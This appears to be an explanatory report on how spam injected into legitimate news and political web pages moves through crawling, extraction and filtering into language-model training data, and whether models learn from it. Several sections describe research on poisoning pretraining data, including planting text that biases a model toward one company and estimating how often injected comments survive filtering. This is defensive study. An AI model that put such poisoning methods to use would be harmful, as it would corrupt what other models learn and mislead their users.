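# How spam injected into web pages affects what language models learn from real political text

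## What is page-level spam injection, and how does a web page become training text?

In page-level spam injection, an outsider places spam text or links on a web page whose main content is legitimate. The spam usually advertises casinos, pornography or dubious medicines. The page that carries it, called the host page, may be a newspaper article, a blog post or a town hall notice. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly on text from the public web. If a crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) collects a host page, the genuine text and the spam can enter the training data together. It is an open question whether this changes what a model later writes about politics, because no known study has trained models on the same political articles with and without the spam. The evidence therefore has to come from audits of training data, experiments that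 plant text on purpose, and research on how developers clean web pages.

A small-town newspaper, for example, might report that the local council voted seven to four to close a library branch, quote two councillors and describe a protest outside the meeting. If the newspaper's website runs on outdated software, an intruder could break in and put forty casino links above the headline and another forty below the last paragraph.

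This page is invented, but real training data contains a similar one. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese news page from mC4, a public multilingual training corpus. Most of the page was ordinary news, but it had gambling text at the beginning and end, and one gambling phrase appeared 67 times.

### What the intruder leaves behind

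Readers of the library article would often notice nothing. The links are in the HTML, the code that a server sends to the browser, along with an instruction not to display them. In *Just Dork and Crawl*, Zagi, Digdo and Shalannanda (2025) examined hacked Indonesian pages, most of them on university and government sites. They found the instruction `display:none` on 51.7% of the pages and links positioned thousands of pixels off screen on 22.8%. Blocks of hidden links are often filled with repeated keywords, and one page contained the word "slot" 715 times.

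*A Taxonomy of Hyperlink Hiding Techniques* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2013) lists older tricks such as white text on a white background and zero-size text. In its sample of Chinese homepages with hidden links, the most common method was a script that hides the links once the page loads. A crawler that does not run scripts would store those links as ordinary text, with little sign that they were meant to be hidden. Attackers also stuff compromised sites with keywords unrelated to gambling, including popular search topics such as elections, according to MITRE's *Stage Capabilities* (2022), an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques.

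Other spam is visible to readers. BuzzFeed News found that intruders had added text and links for rehab centres and a cannabis vaporizer to a 2009 article on drug policy in the Canadian magazine *Spacing*. While the magazine was still dealing with the problem, somebody added a plug for an online gun shop. The change can be as small as half a sentence. In a book review on journalism professor Dan Kennedy's website, an intruder inserted "As my friend from DFY Links says" before one of Kennedy's own remarks. DFY Links sells search-engine marketing. A reader who did not know the original would have little reason to doubt the sentence, and a program that looks for casino vocabulary would not flag it.

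Spammers can post comments without breaking into the site, using a script that fills in the comment form under the library article with a compliment and a link. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that comments generally appear as plain text in a page's HTML, next to the article. Ads from automated ad networks are generally missing from that HTML because a script fetches them after the page has loaded.

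An intruder may also leave the library article unchanged and add new pages elsewhere on the newspaper's domain. Sucuri's *The Case of Hidden Spam Pages* describes a hacked site that used WordPress, the most common software for running websites. A malicious plug-in hid the site's casino pages from its administrators. IntelFusions' *Hackers hijack Brazilian government sites to rig search* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which a group installed a module on government servers that relayed requests for certain addresses to the group's own machines. This made a gambling promotion appear to come from a city hall. Spam added this way shares the article's domain name but has a separate address, so a crawler stores the two as separate pages.

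With cloaking, a server shows search engines or other crawlers different content from what people see. The script on the newspaper's server might add the casino links only when a search engine requests the library article. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit promotion, describes attackers who do the reverse, showing crawlers a harmless page and people the harmful one. The text that enters a training corpus therefore depends on how the attacker's script classifies the crawler. A script that reacts only to Google's crawler would presumably send the clean article to every other visitor, including other crawlers.

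Spammers also buy news domains whose owners let the registration lapse. Stulberg's *How Spammers Hijack Abandoned URLs to Spread SEO Garbage Across the Internet* describes what happened to *The Morningside Post*, a student news site at Columbia University. The buyer kept the old articles, replaced the authors' names with "Morningside" and later "Writer", and added an advertorial for a drone photography company. After Stulberg made enquiries, new posts appeared, including a political one about Donald Trump and drone policy. A search marketer told Stulberg that such posts are filler, meant to get the site past a human reviewer.

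SBC News' *Illegal gambling ads hijack Scottish Border Council website* (2026) reports that 16 of 69 community council listings on a Scottish council's website led to illegal gambling material. A local web directory had hosted 15 of the 16 pages before it shut down and someone hijacked it.

### Why spammers want a respectable host

Spammers usually inject links to raise a page's search ranking. Search engines have long ranked a page higher when other sites link to it, and links from well-regarded sites count for more. Forty links on a newspaper's website can therefore lift a casino in the results even if no reader clicks on them. BuzzFeed News described a link marketplace, Sape, where buyers could choose sites by topic, country, language and rank, at prices from under one cent to about $17.70 per week or month.

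Extra pages on a trusted domain work a little differently, because they benefit from the domain's reputation. Google states in its spam policies that it generally assumes a new page matches the overall quality of the other pages on its domain. Anyone who can put a casino page on a newspaper's site can profit from that assumption. In 2024 Google introduced separate policies against two forms of this practice, which it calls expired domain abuse and site reputation abuse (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024).

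So the spammer probably chose the library article for the newspaper's rank, not out of any interest in libraries. This suggests two consequences for what a model learns about politics. The spam seldom contains political arguments, so any political effect would have to be indirect. The trade also favours reputable sites, which are the ones developers most want in their training data.

Spammers now also try to manipulate AI-generated answers, and Google now counts such attempts as spam. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a Chinese network of 1,985 accounts that had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles, written so that AI assistants would find and cite them. Unlike injected spam, these articles are entirely promotional and were published without anyone having to break into a page.

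Page-level injection differs in the same way from sites that are spam throughout, such as link farms. A developer can block a link farm without losing any journalism, but blocking the newspaper removes the library report and everything else its staff wrote.

Propaganda sites differ from pages with injected spam because the article itself is the harmful content. A fabricated story about a politician puts a false claim directly into a model's training text, whereas a casino link injected into a real article contains no claim about the article's subject. Propagandists may still break into websites the same way spammers do. Security Affairs describes a campaign, exposed in 2020, whose operators compromised news websites to publish false stories against NATO for readers in Lithuania, Latvia and Poland. Because the political text in such cases is fake, they provide little evidence about genuine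 articles with spam around them.

### From the page to the model

Developers prepare web text differently, but *FLUX* (2026), a paper on building training data, says existing pipelines share largely the same core design. The library article would go through roughly these steps.

**Crawling.** Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its crawler saves the HTML the server sends without running scripts, so all eighty casino links go into the archive, whether or not visitors to the page can see them.

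**Text extraction** turns the HTML into plain text, ideally keeping the article and dropping menus and other surrounding parts of the page. Common Crawl also offers ready-made text, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model, avoided it because it contains leftovers from menus. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, set its extraction tool to leave comments out, which would remove a good deal of comment spam. Extraction might remove the casino links along with the menus, or it might keep them if the spammer has formatted them as paragraphs. The remaining text forms one document, the unit of training text.

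**Language identification.** A small classifier estimates which language the document is in. The pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested keeps a document if its estimated probability of being English is above 0.65. A short English article between two long blocks of Indonesian casino terms could plausibly fall below that threshold.

Many pages exist in several copies, so developers remove the duplicates, a step called **deduplication**. They usually start by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of each document's text, and keeping one document per hash. For the corpus *CuraWeb* (2026), this cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. One added link changes the hash, so a clean copy and a hacked copy of the library article would both remain. Looser matching can group the two together, and whether the spam stays then depends on which copy the developer keeps. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open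 language model, developers kept the most recently crawled document in each group. If an article was hacked years after publication, that could well be the copy with the spam.

**Quality filtering.** Blocklists remove known spam domains, but a local newspaper is unlikely to be on one. Simple rules then remove documents that are too short or too repetitive, and a trained classifier scores the rest. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), another language model, developers used a model to score each document on several qualities, including factual accuracy and "web noise". Graf and colleagues point out that such filters operate on whole documents, so the council report and its casino links are kept or removed together. Developers cannot simply make these filters very strict, because every filtering decision trades quality against the volume of text, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes.

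**Packing** joins several documents into one training sequence of fixed length, so the library report may sit between a recipe and a phone review. Some developers use intra-document masking, which stops the model from drawing on one document while it processes another in the same sequence. This masking does not separate the library report from spam inside the same document.

The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely next time. This is called next-token prediction. On this page, the model has to predict the newspaper's headline after forty casino links, and more casino links after the account of the protest.

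### Three possible effects on a model

The spam might change which words and subjects the model associates with each other. The most obvious sign would be a model that starts a paragraph about the town council and drifts into betting offers. This is most likely in a base model, which has not yet had the later training that turns it into an assistant. Zhang and colleagues observed something related in GPT models, which tend to answer one spam phrase with others. They suspect, but have not proved, that this happens because the phrases constantly appear side by side in the training data. However, this finding only links spam phrases to each other and doesn't show that a model would also link spam to a council.

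A single answer would not reveal subtler shifts. Graf and colleagues looked for them by planting text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared pairs of answers that were identical except for the swapped names, to see which one the model assigned a higher probability. Researchers could run the same comparison with two parties or two candidates.

Credibility judgments are about sources. A model might have learned that text from this newspaper's domain tends to come with casino links, and so treat the newspaper like other spam-ridden sites. If asked, it would then rate the newspaper as less reliable than a similar one with a clean website. The effect could also appear when no one asks about reliability. If the newspaper reports a vote of seven to four and a rival reports six to five, the model might repeat the rival's figure.

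Framing is which aspects of a political topic a text emphasises and which position it favours. Asked why towns close libraries, one model might begin with budget savings and another with the people who lose a place to study, and both answers could be accurate. Injected passages, such as those promoting rehab centres in the *Spacing* article on drug policy, might shift a model's framing directly. Filtering out spam could also shift it. If filters discard hacked pages whole, and if small newspapers with old software are hacked more often than national ones, the corpus loses proportionally more local reporting than national reporting. A model trained on the remaining text might explain library closures mainly in the terms used by finance ministries and national newspapers, even if its training data contained no spam.

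## How much injected spam is on news and political pages, and how much of it reaches training data?

Nobody has published the share of news or political pages that carry injected spam. Measuring it would require checking the HTML of a random sample of such pages. So far, researchers have searched for spam and recorded where they found it. They have found it on the websites of newspapers, ministries and courts, but their results don't show how common it is there. Many of the counts are of websites or servers rather than pages, and some cover spam on separate pages that contain no genuine article.

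There is better evidence on how much injected spam reaches training data. Graf and colleagues simulated comments that outsiders add to web pages and followed them through a real training pipeline. Their figures imply that an injected comment has roughly a 4% chance of reaching the training corpus. Nobody has made the same calculation for casino links, which look quite different from comments.

### Counts of hacked and abused sites

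In 2019 BuzzFeed News found more than 8,000 English-language websites listed on the link marketplace Sape, including those of American political organisations and international children's charities. A listing means only that someone has offered to place links on the site. Sape said most of its users were the sites' genuine owners, but BuzzFeed News confirmed injected links on several listed sites. One belonged to Jeff Connaughton, a former White House lawyer who wrote a memoir about advising Joe Biden. Links on his site promoted fitness classes, a home chlamydia test and the United Arab Emirates' ambassador to Washington, so the advertised subject is occasionally political.

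BuzzFeed News also obtained a spreadsheet of allegedly compromised sites linked to a different seller. Its reporters emailed a sample of the most-linked sites, and more than 20% of those contacted reported a hack. The true proportion on that list could be higher, because owners often don't know their sites have been hacked. Injected links were on the website of OutRage!, a British LGBTQ rights group, for about five years before a reporter asked about them.

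The number of affected pages per site varies widely. On one American lifestyle blog, an intruder altered 500 of roughly 2,000 posts. A search marketer told BuzzFeed News that Sape links almost always go in the header, footer or sidebar of the homepage. Developers want text extraction to drop those parts of a page, so a link in the body of an article is more likely to reach training data.

In Indonesia, Zagi and colleagues confirmed gambling spam on 346 pages between 27 May and 25 June 2025. The pages belonged to 147 websites, including 65 academic and 39 government sites. The researchers found the pages through automated Google searches for nine gambling words within Indonesia's .id domains. This method misses spam that uses none of those words, and it cannot show what share of pages contain spam because it does not count clean pages.

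Much of the Indonesian spam was intermittent. It disappeared and later returned on 150 of the pages, and one page went through 112 such cycles. The median time to the first clean-up was about 33 hours. Whether a crawler stores the spam may therefore depend on the day it visits.

Mascellino (2026), in *Gambling Goblin Turns Brazilian Government Sites Into SEO Weapons*, summarises research by the security firm Check Point on the group that relayed requests from Brazilian government servers to its own gambling pages. Municipal administrations made up the largest share of the victims, which also included a ministry, a state legislative assembly, several courts of accounts and some local news organisations. *Malicious Apache Modules Hijack Brazilian Government Site Traffic to Push Betting Pages* (The Hacker News, 2026) points out that the published material gives no count of compromised servers.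 *Widespread gov.br Subdomain Abuse*, from the security firm Hunt.io, counts more than 630,000 addresses in another spam operation on hijacked government subdomains. Those addresses belong to separate spam pages, so the count doesn't show how many genuine government pages contained added text.

A campaign against Windows servers is closer to page-level injection. Elastic Security Labs' *BADIIS to the Bone* reports more than 1,800 compromised servers, most of them in China and Vietnam. About 8%, or roughly 145, belonged to government bodies, and the victims also included media outlets. The malware could insert a block of links into a genuine page, directly after the opening body tag. However, it did this only for certain search engines' crawlers, so the links may well never have reached Common Crawl.

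In some widely reported cases, the spam pages contain no genuine text. In 2025 spammers filled a vaccine advice domain of the US health department with thousands of AI-generated articles on popular search topics such as video games and restaurants, according to TechRadar's *US government vaccine hub, other sites abused in cyberattack*. The campaign also hit websites linked to the broadcaster NPR and to Stanford University. A model trained on those pages could associate the vaccine domain with unrelated topics, but it would not see the spam and vaccine advice in the same document.

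The studies that come closest to measuring a rate share a limitation. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024) monitored cloud-hosted web addresses of governments, universities, large companies and popular websites for three years. As their list grew from 1.5 million to 3.1 million addresses, they found 20,904 hijacks, or just under seven for every thousand addresses on the final list. Search spam accounted for 75% of the abuse, and a third of the hijacks lasted more than 65 days. But the organisations had stopped using the hijacked addresses and forgotten to delete them, so the spammers were filling empty sites rather than adding spam to existing text.

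*Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) covers pages that repeat words from the requested web address, as many internal search pages do. Spammers had used such pages on 60,638 domains to display promotional phrases. These domains included 8,006 of the 100,000 most popular websites, or about 8%. Such a search page usually contains the spam phrase and some menus, but again no article.

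### The polluted share of Chinese text in mC4

The studies above look at the live web, while Zhang and colleagues examined mC4, a training corpus built from Common Crawl. A direct count put the polluted share of its Chinese text at 2.14%, and an indirect estimate put it at 3.13%.

Both numbers depend on how a model's vocabulary is built. The software starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new entry. A phrase that is common enough in the corpus becomes a single token, and tokens formed early, which have low ID numbers, tend to be more frequent than later ones. Zhang and colleagues built such a vocabulary from a random part of mC4, then used a language model, supplied with Google results for each token, to identify polluted tokens, which stand for spam phrases.

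For the estimate, they worked out each token's frequency from its number in the vocabulary:

frequency of token *i* = e^a × i^b

They fitted the constants *a* and *b* on four other corpora. Multiplying each token's frequency by its length in bytes gives the amount of text it accounts for. The polluted share is the total for polluted tokens divided by the total for all Chinese tokens. Checking the polluted tokens in mC4 itself produced the lower figure, so the estimate was too high by almost half. The estimate is mainly useful when a company keeps its corpus secret and only the vocabulary is public.

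Both percentages measure polluted text rather than polluted pages. If the town council's library report were in Chinese and had casino links around it, only the gambling phrases would count as polluted. A pornography site would also count only for its spam phrases. The share of pages with some pollution could therefore be well above 2%, or below it if a small number of pages repeat the same phrases hundreds of times.

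The definition of pollution is also broad, including phrases such as "watch online" and "free video" that could come from legitimate video sites. Most importantly, the count does not separate hacked pages from sites that are entirely spam. The Chinese news page with gambling text at both ends shows that the total includes some host pages, but one example is not enough to estimate their share.

### Following an injected comment through the pipeline

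Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. It estimates the inclusion probability, which is the chance that text injected on a page ends up in the final training corpus. Three things have to happen. An outsider must be able to add text to the page, the text must survive crawling and extraction, and the document must pass the filters. The inclusion probability is the product of the three:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

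For the first term, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them.

For the second, they simulated the injection to avoid tampering with real websites. In stored copies of the pages, they replaced existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then extracted the text with Resiliparse, the tool used for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. The injected text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases.

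The third term comes from running the documents through Dolma 3's filters. Rules on features such as length and repetition let 28.8% of the documents through. Of those, 40.4% passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of those that did also passed the quality classifier. Deduplication made no difference. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall pass rate of 5.5%.

The whole calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives a slightly higher 0.15%. For a million crawled pages, the numbers work out like this:

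| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Injected text survives extraction | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| Document passes the rules | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
| Document passes the English checks | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| Document passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | about 1,340 |

The 0.13% describes what would happen if someone tried to comment on every crawled page and succeeded wherever comments exist, not how much injected text is in training data today. Many sites would block the attempt. In a separate count, whose totals do not match those of the main sample, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (about 23%) accepted them without an account. Applying that proportion would lower the result to roughly 0.03%. Even this may be too high, since some sites have defences against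 bots that are not visible in the HTML.

If a page already has injected text, the first term doesn't apply. Its chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about one in 25, which is the 4% mentioned at the start.

Most of the losses have little to do with the injection. When Graf and colleagues left the natural comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5% when they replaced those comments with injected text. Of every thousand such pages, the filters would have discarded 928 anyway, and the injected text accounts for at most 17 more. The researchers conclude that the injection had no significant effect on filtering. However, they compared injected comments only with ordinary ones, and pages with no comments might pass more often than either.

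Language is another main reason for discarding pages. The English checks remove six in ten of the documents that reach them, presumably mostly ones in other languages. An English newspaper article would pass these checks easily. If it passed the other filters at the average rate, a comment injected into it would have about a 10% chance of reaching the training data (0.719 × 0.288 × 0.471). This estimate is rough because the study does not report separate results for news or politics, and the quality threshold in Dolma 3 depends on a document's topic.

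The 4% figure is probably too high for blocks of casino links and too low for subtle edits. The test used short, fluent sentences, which do not stand out in a comment section. Eighty links, most containing the word "slot", could violate the pipeline's repetition rules, and the pipeline would then discard the library report along with the links. The half-sentence about DFY Links in Dan Kennedy's book review would be harder to catch than any comment, because it is part of a paragraph that extraction is supposed to keep.

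Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the corpus. Filtering removes most of the crawl, so the injected documents that survive would make up more than 0.13% of what is left. This estimate assumes an attacker who reaches every page with comments. Graf and colleagues trained their own models to test whether such an amount would change a model's answers.

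All these rates come from one open pipeline. Companies that run their own crawlers and filters could get quite different results.

### Text in the HTML and text that scripts add

Comments do well in this test partly because they are in the HTML itself. Common Crawl does a static crawl, which runs no scripts. Other crawlers do a rendered crawl, in which an automated browser loads the page, runs its scripts and saves the result. Graf and colleagues posted a comment on a WordPress site running on their own machines and found the same text in the static and rendered versions. In their larger count, 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress.

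By contrast, the researchers found no text adverts from automated ad networks in the static HTML of 330,567 pages, although they detected more than a million advertising slots. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that a script would fill later. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser. Most slots now contained an advert, but in 76% of all slots it was inside a frame from another website, and the browser keeps the frame's contents separate from the page. Only 5.6% of the slots contained text in the page itself, and all of it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code.

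The study left out sponsored articles, affiliate links and adverts that a publisher's own server writes into the page. These can be ordinary text in the HTML, like the rest of the article. The finding that ad networks add almost nothing to training data therefore doesn't apply to advertising in general.

The same technical detail can keep political text out of the archive. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) checked archived pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media content. DFRLab found no article text in any of them, because a script loaded the articles only after the page had opened (*Pravda in the pipeline*, April 2026).

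This also helps in judging the hack of 16 November 2026, which affected several major news sites. An attacker added malicious code to scripts from Optimizely, a company whose software lets websites test different versions of their pages. The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026) reports that at least 178 organisations were affected, including CNN and the BBC. *A crypto- and credit-card-stealing hack infected the websites of the BBC, CNN* (Benton, 2026) also names Fox News and NPR. The code was active for most of the day and was meant to steal card details and replace cryptocurrency wallet addresses with the attacker's own.

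The altered code was in script files, which the articles' HTML referred to just as it had before the attack. A static crawl doesn't run scripts, so it should have stored the same article text that day as on any other. This is inferred from how the scripts work, and nobody is known to have checked the archived pages. A rendered crawl would have run the altered code, but the most likely change to the text would be a different wallet address on the few pages that display one. Although the hack was serious for visitors, it probably doesn't affect what a model learns about politics.

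### Hidden links and cloaked pages

Injected casino links are usually invisible to readers, and it is not clear whether they survive text extraction. There is no known test of this on hacked pages. A tool that only strips HTML tags would keep the hidden words. A more sophisticated tool could look for an instruction such as `display:none` and drop the text, but only if the instruction is in the page itself, because a static crawl does not apply separate style files.

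The closest evidence comes from traps for AI crawlers. Some website owners generate endless worthless pages to waste a crawler's time, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tests whether such pages survive the preparation of training data. Pages from one trap, Iocaine, contained only a title, metadata and links. The extraction tool Trafilatura found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 pages. Two other extraction tools kept the link text, but a quality filter later removed the pages.

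Unlike the trap pages, a hacked article has real paragraphs. Trafilatura might well keep the library report and drop the casino links around it, which would be ideal. The other tools would probably keep the links too, so the quality filter would receive a document that mixes journalism and spam. The trap pages contained nothing worth keeping, so they don't show how the filter would handle that mix.

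The way spam is hidden could also affect how much of it a filter catches. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examines web pages that contain instructions for AI systems, often in text that people cannot see. On 788 pages the text was in an element no more than one pixel wide or high, and 270 pages used `display:none` or a similar setting. A tool that checks only for `display:none` would miss the larger group. About half of the Indonesian gambling pages used `display:none`, so the same tool might catch a larger share of the casino spam.

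The second open question is whether hacked sites serve cloaked spam to Common Crawl's crawler. The known attacks mostly suggest that they do not. *Fighting Malicious SEO Campaigns at a National Level* (Steding-Jessen and Hoepers, 2025) describes campaigns on hacked Brazilian sites. Steding-Jessen and Hoepers, who work for CERT.br, Brazil's national computer emergency response team, requested an educational site's homepage twice, once normally and once under the name of Google's crawler. The spam appeared only in the second version. They report that these campaigns show the spam only to search engines' crawlers and to people who arrive from search results.

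The malware that Elastic Security Labs analysed also checked for specific crawlers, those of Google, Bing and the South Korean search engines Naver and Daum. Another program, Gamshen, altered pages only for Google's crawler, according to TechRadar's *Windows servers hijacked to boost Google rankings for dodgy gambling sites*. Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself as CCBot, which matches none of these, so it should receive the clean article from such servers. The cloaking would then unintentionally keep the spam out of the training data.

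Some injected spam is shown to crawlers other than Google's. The Chinese news page in mC4 came from Common Crawl, so Common Crawl's crawler must have received the gambling text. The hidden links that Zagi and colleagues found also suggest that many spammers do not cloak at all, since a spammer who shows links only to Google has little need to hide them from readers.

Researchers could answer much of this question using Common Crawl's public archive. They could take a list of pages with confirmed spam, look up the archived copies from the same weeks and count how many contain it. No such comparison seems to exist. Without one, researchers can infer little about the amount of spam in training data from counts of cloaked servers, such as Elastic's 1,800.

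### From the archive into the model

A model does not necessarily learn everything in the archive. DFRLab tested this with propaganda by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the original wording.

One of the articles came from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any content from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages that year.

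Meta may have filtered out the Doppelgänger pages before training, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording. This test does not show which happened. Models tend to reproduce passages that appear many times in their training data, and the RT story may well have been copied on other websites, so the 17 archived copies do not necessarily explain the difference. A text can also influence a model that cannot reproduce it. The audit establishes that the number of archived pages is a poor guide to what a model has memorised.

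Commercial text also reached the training data. The model could supply phone numbers and web addresses from company announcements that Glassbridge sites had hosted, and it almost exactly reproduced a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster about a documentary on the Iraq War. Unlike the network's articles, these announcements were in the static HTML. They show that promotional text of little value can pass a large developer's filters, although they are not injected spam.

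The model's training data ended in December 2023, so the audit leaves out most of what has happened since. In November 2024, Common Crawl held 37 English-language articles from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. A year later it held about 40,000. DFRLab had no base model large and recent enough to test them on.

Repetition may matter for hacked pages too, because spammers reuse their links. Zagi and colleagues found nine web addresses that each appeared on 21 different hacked pages. The library report beside those links might exist only once, so if both reach the training data, the model is more likely to memorise the spam than the council's vote.

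## Does a model learn to link the spam with the article around it?

A model trained on a hacked page probably learns only a weak connection between the spam and the article. It learns that casino text sometimes comes before or after news, but it is unlikely to connect a councillor in the story with gambling, because nothing on the page says that the councillor gambles. Nobody has measured the effect on hacked pages, so this answer is based mostly on how next-token prediction works. Experiments with unrelated documents, random noise and invented facts give some idea of how large the effect could be.

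### A news page with gambling text at both ends

The Chinese news page that Zhang and colleagues found in mC4 contains the name of a lottery game 67 times. The spam surrounds the article, as in the library example. The stored copy of the page dates from October 2019. Zhang and colleagues don't give the article's subject, but the page's address contains "duhougan", which in Chinese usually means a reader's response to a book, so the article was probably not political.

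The loss measures how poor the model's next-token predictions are, and training lowers it. *Regret Pre-training* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a change to the usual training method, gives the standard loss in a form equivalent to this:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here x_t is the token at position t, T is the number of tokens, and P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model expected adds almost nothing to the sum, and a surprising one adds a lot. Because the loss is a sum over positions, it splits neatly into three parts:

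total loss = loss on the opening spam + loss on the article + loss on the closing spam

In the opening spam, the model predicts casino words only from earlier casino words, because the article comes later. Training on this part can therefore link spam phrases only to each other, which fits the explanation Zhang and colleagues suggest for GPT models that answer one spam phrase with more spam.

The article's headline comes next, and the model has to predict it from the casino links alone. This can teach it that news sometimes follows a block of links. A few sentences into the article, the model can predict the next words much better from the article's own text. The links don't help predict how the council voted, so training should gradually teach the model to ignore them.

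A model can learn to link the article to the spam at the point where the closing spam begins. The first casino token comes right after the account of the protest, so training makes such a token slightly more likely after that kind of text. The model can then predict later spam tokens from the spam before them, and if the same phrases appeared at the top of the page, it can copy them.

The first casino token can add much more to the loss than each later repetition. For example, if the model gave the first token a probability of 0.1% and each repetition 90%, the first would add 6.9 to the total loss, using natural logarithms, and each repetition about 0.105. The first token would then add as much as about 65 repetitions combined. In GPT's vocabulary the lottery game's name is a single token, so each of its 67 appearances is one prediction. Most of them would teach the model to predict the phrase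 itself and do little to link it to the article.

The spam doesn't change what the article says, so the model is still trained to predict that the council voted seven to four, just as it would be on a clean copy of the page. Spam at the end of the page can't serve as context for the article, because the model predicts each word using only the text before it. It could still have an indirect influence, because the training adjustments that make casino words more likely after the protest also alter how the model processes the words about the protest. How much this matters is unknown.

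A different training method could remove some of this protection. In *Regret Pre-training*, the model makes a second set of predictions that also use the text that follows, and training pulls its ordinary predictions towards these. This raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 30.2% to 33.9%, so developers may have a reason to try it. On a hacked page, however, the second set of predictions would draw on the spam at the end as well as the article.

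### How often casino text would follow an article

The size of the link should depend on how common such pages are. The following calculation is reasoning, not an experimental finding. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 training articles about library closures ends in casino text. If the model gives this continuation a probability of p, its average loss at the end of an article is:

−0.001 × log p − 0.999 × log(1 − p)

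Training loss is lowest when p, the probability the model gives to casino text after an article on library closures, is 0.001. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match the real frequencies, would therefore continue with casino text after about 0.1% of such articles. If it wrote 10,000 of them and carried on past the end of each, about ten would be followed by betting offers. Many applications would produce fewer, because they discard very unlikely tokens when generating text.

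A model can learn to link casino text with a subject only if the spam rate differs between subjects. If 1 in 1,000 articles on every subject ended in casino text, this 0.1% would have nothing to do with libraries, and the model would only have learned something about web pages in general. If the rate were instead 1 in 1,000 for local politics and 1 in 10,000 for national politics, casino text would be ten times as likely after a local story, though still rare. Nobody has published such rates, so it isn't known whether local and national politics differ in this way.

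The model may also learn to predict the spam from clues that are more reliable than the article's subject. For instance, leftover menu text from an old website template could be a stronger sign of spam than the word "council". The model would then associate casino text mainly with a type of website.

The link from the spam to the article is probably even weaker than the link from the article to the spam. Much of the casino text on the web is on sites that contain nothing else, so after a block of casino links, a model would mostly predict more of them.

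### Unrelated documents in the same training sequence

Researchers have studied a related problem that arises from packing. For years, developers usually put a marker at the end of each document, joined the documents together and cut the result into pieces of equal length. Through attention, the model could draw on all the earlier tokens in a piece, so its context for a report on a council meeting could include an unrelated recipe.

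Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, tested whether letting tokens attend to other documents does harm. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 150 billion tokens, with and without intra-document masking, which prevents this. They measured perplexity, a version of the loss that is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 9 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

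Masking lowered average perplexity from 9.17 to 8.41 with sequences of 2,048 tokens, and from 9.07 to 8.08 with sequences of 8,192 tokens. It also raised accuracy on factual questions that the models had to answer from memory, from 10.3% to 11.6% with the shorter sequences and from 8.0% to 11.0% with the longer ones. Masking made training about 4% slower.

Zhao and colleagues also measured where the models directed their attention. They placed 256 tokens from one document before an unrelated document, with an end marker between them. At the 256th token of the second document, models trained without masking still directed 45% to 52% of their attention to the first.

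These models had not learned to ignore irrelevant text, even when a marker told them that a new document had begun. This suggests that casino links above a headline could make it harder for a model to learn from the article, but not that the model would come to associate libraries with casinos. The harm from hacked pages should also be much smaller than these figures suggest, because the experiment mixed unrelated documents throughout training, whereas hacked pages are probably a small part of a corpus. Attention is also an imperfect measure of influence, since a model can attend to a token without making much use of it.

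*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines another side effect of packing. Cutting the joined text into equal pieces splits many documents in two. In the paper's example, a news report about an earthquake at 7 a.m. on a Monday is followed by a summary that mentions "Monday morning". If the cut removes the report, the model has to predict "Monday morning" without having seen when the earthquake happened, and it may learn to make up details.

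Their solution was to arrange documents so that each one fits into a sequence whole, unless it is longer than the sequence itself. They trained models with 13 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. One comparison, with sequences of 2,048 tokens, separates the effect of masking from the effect of keeping documents whole:

| Measure | No masking | Masking | Masking and whole documents |
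|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.64 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Reading comprehension | 46.71% | 47.92% | 48.92% |
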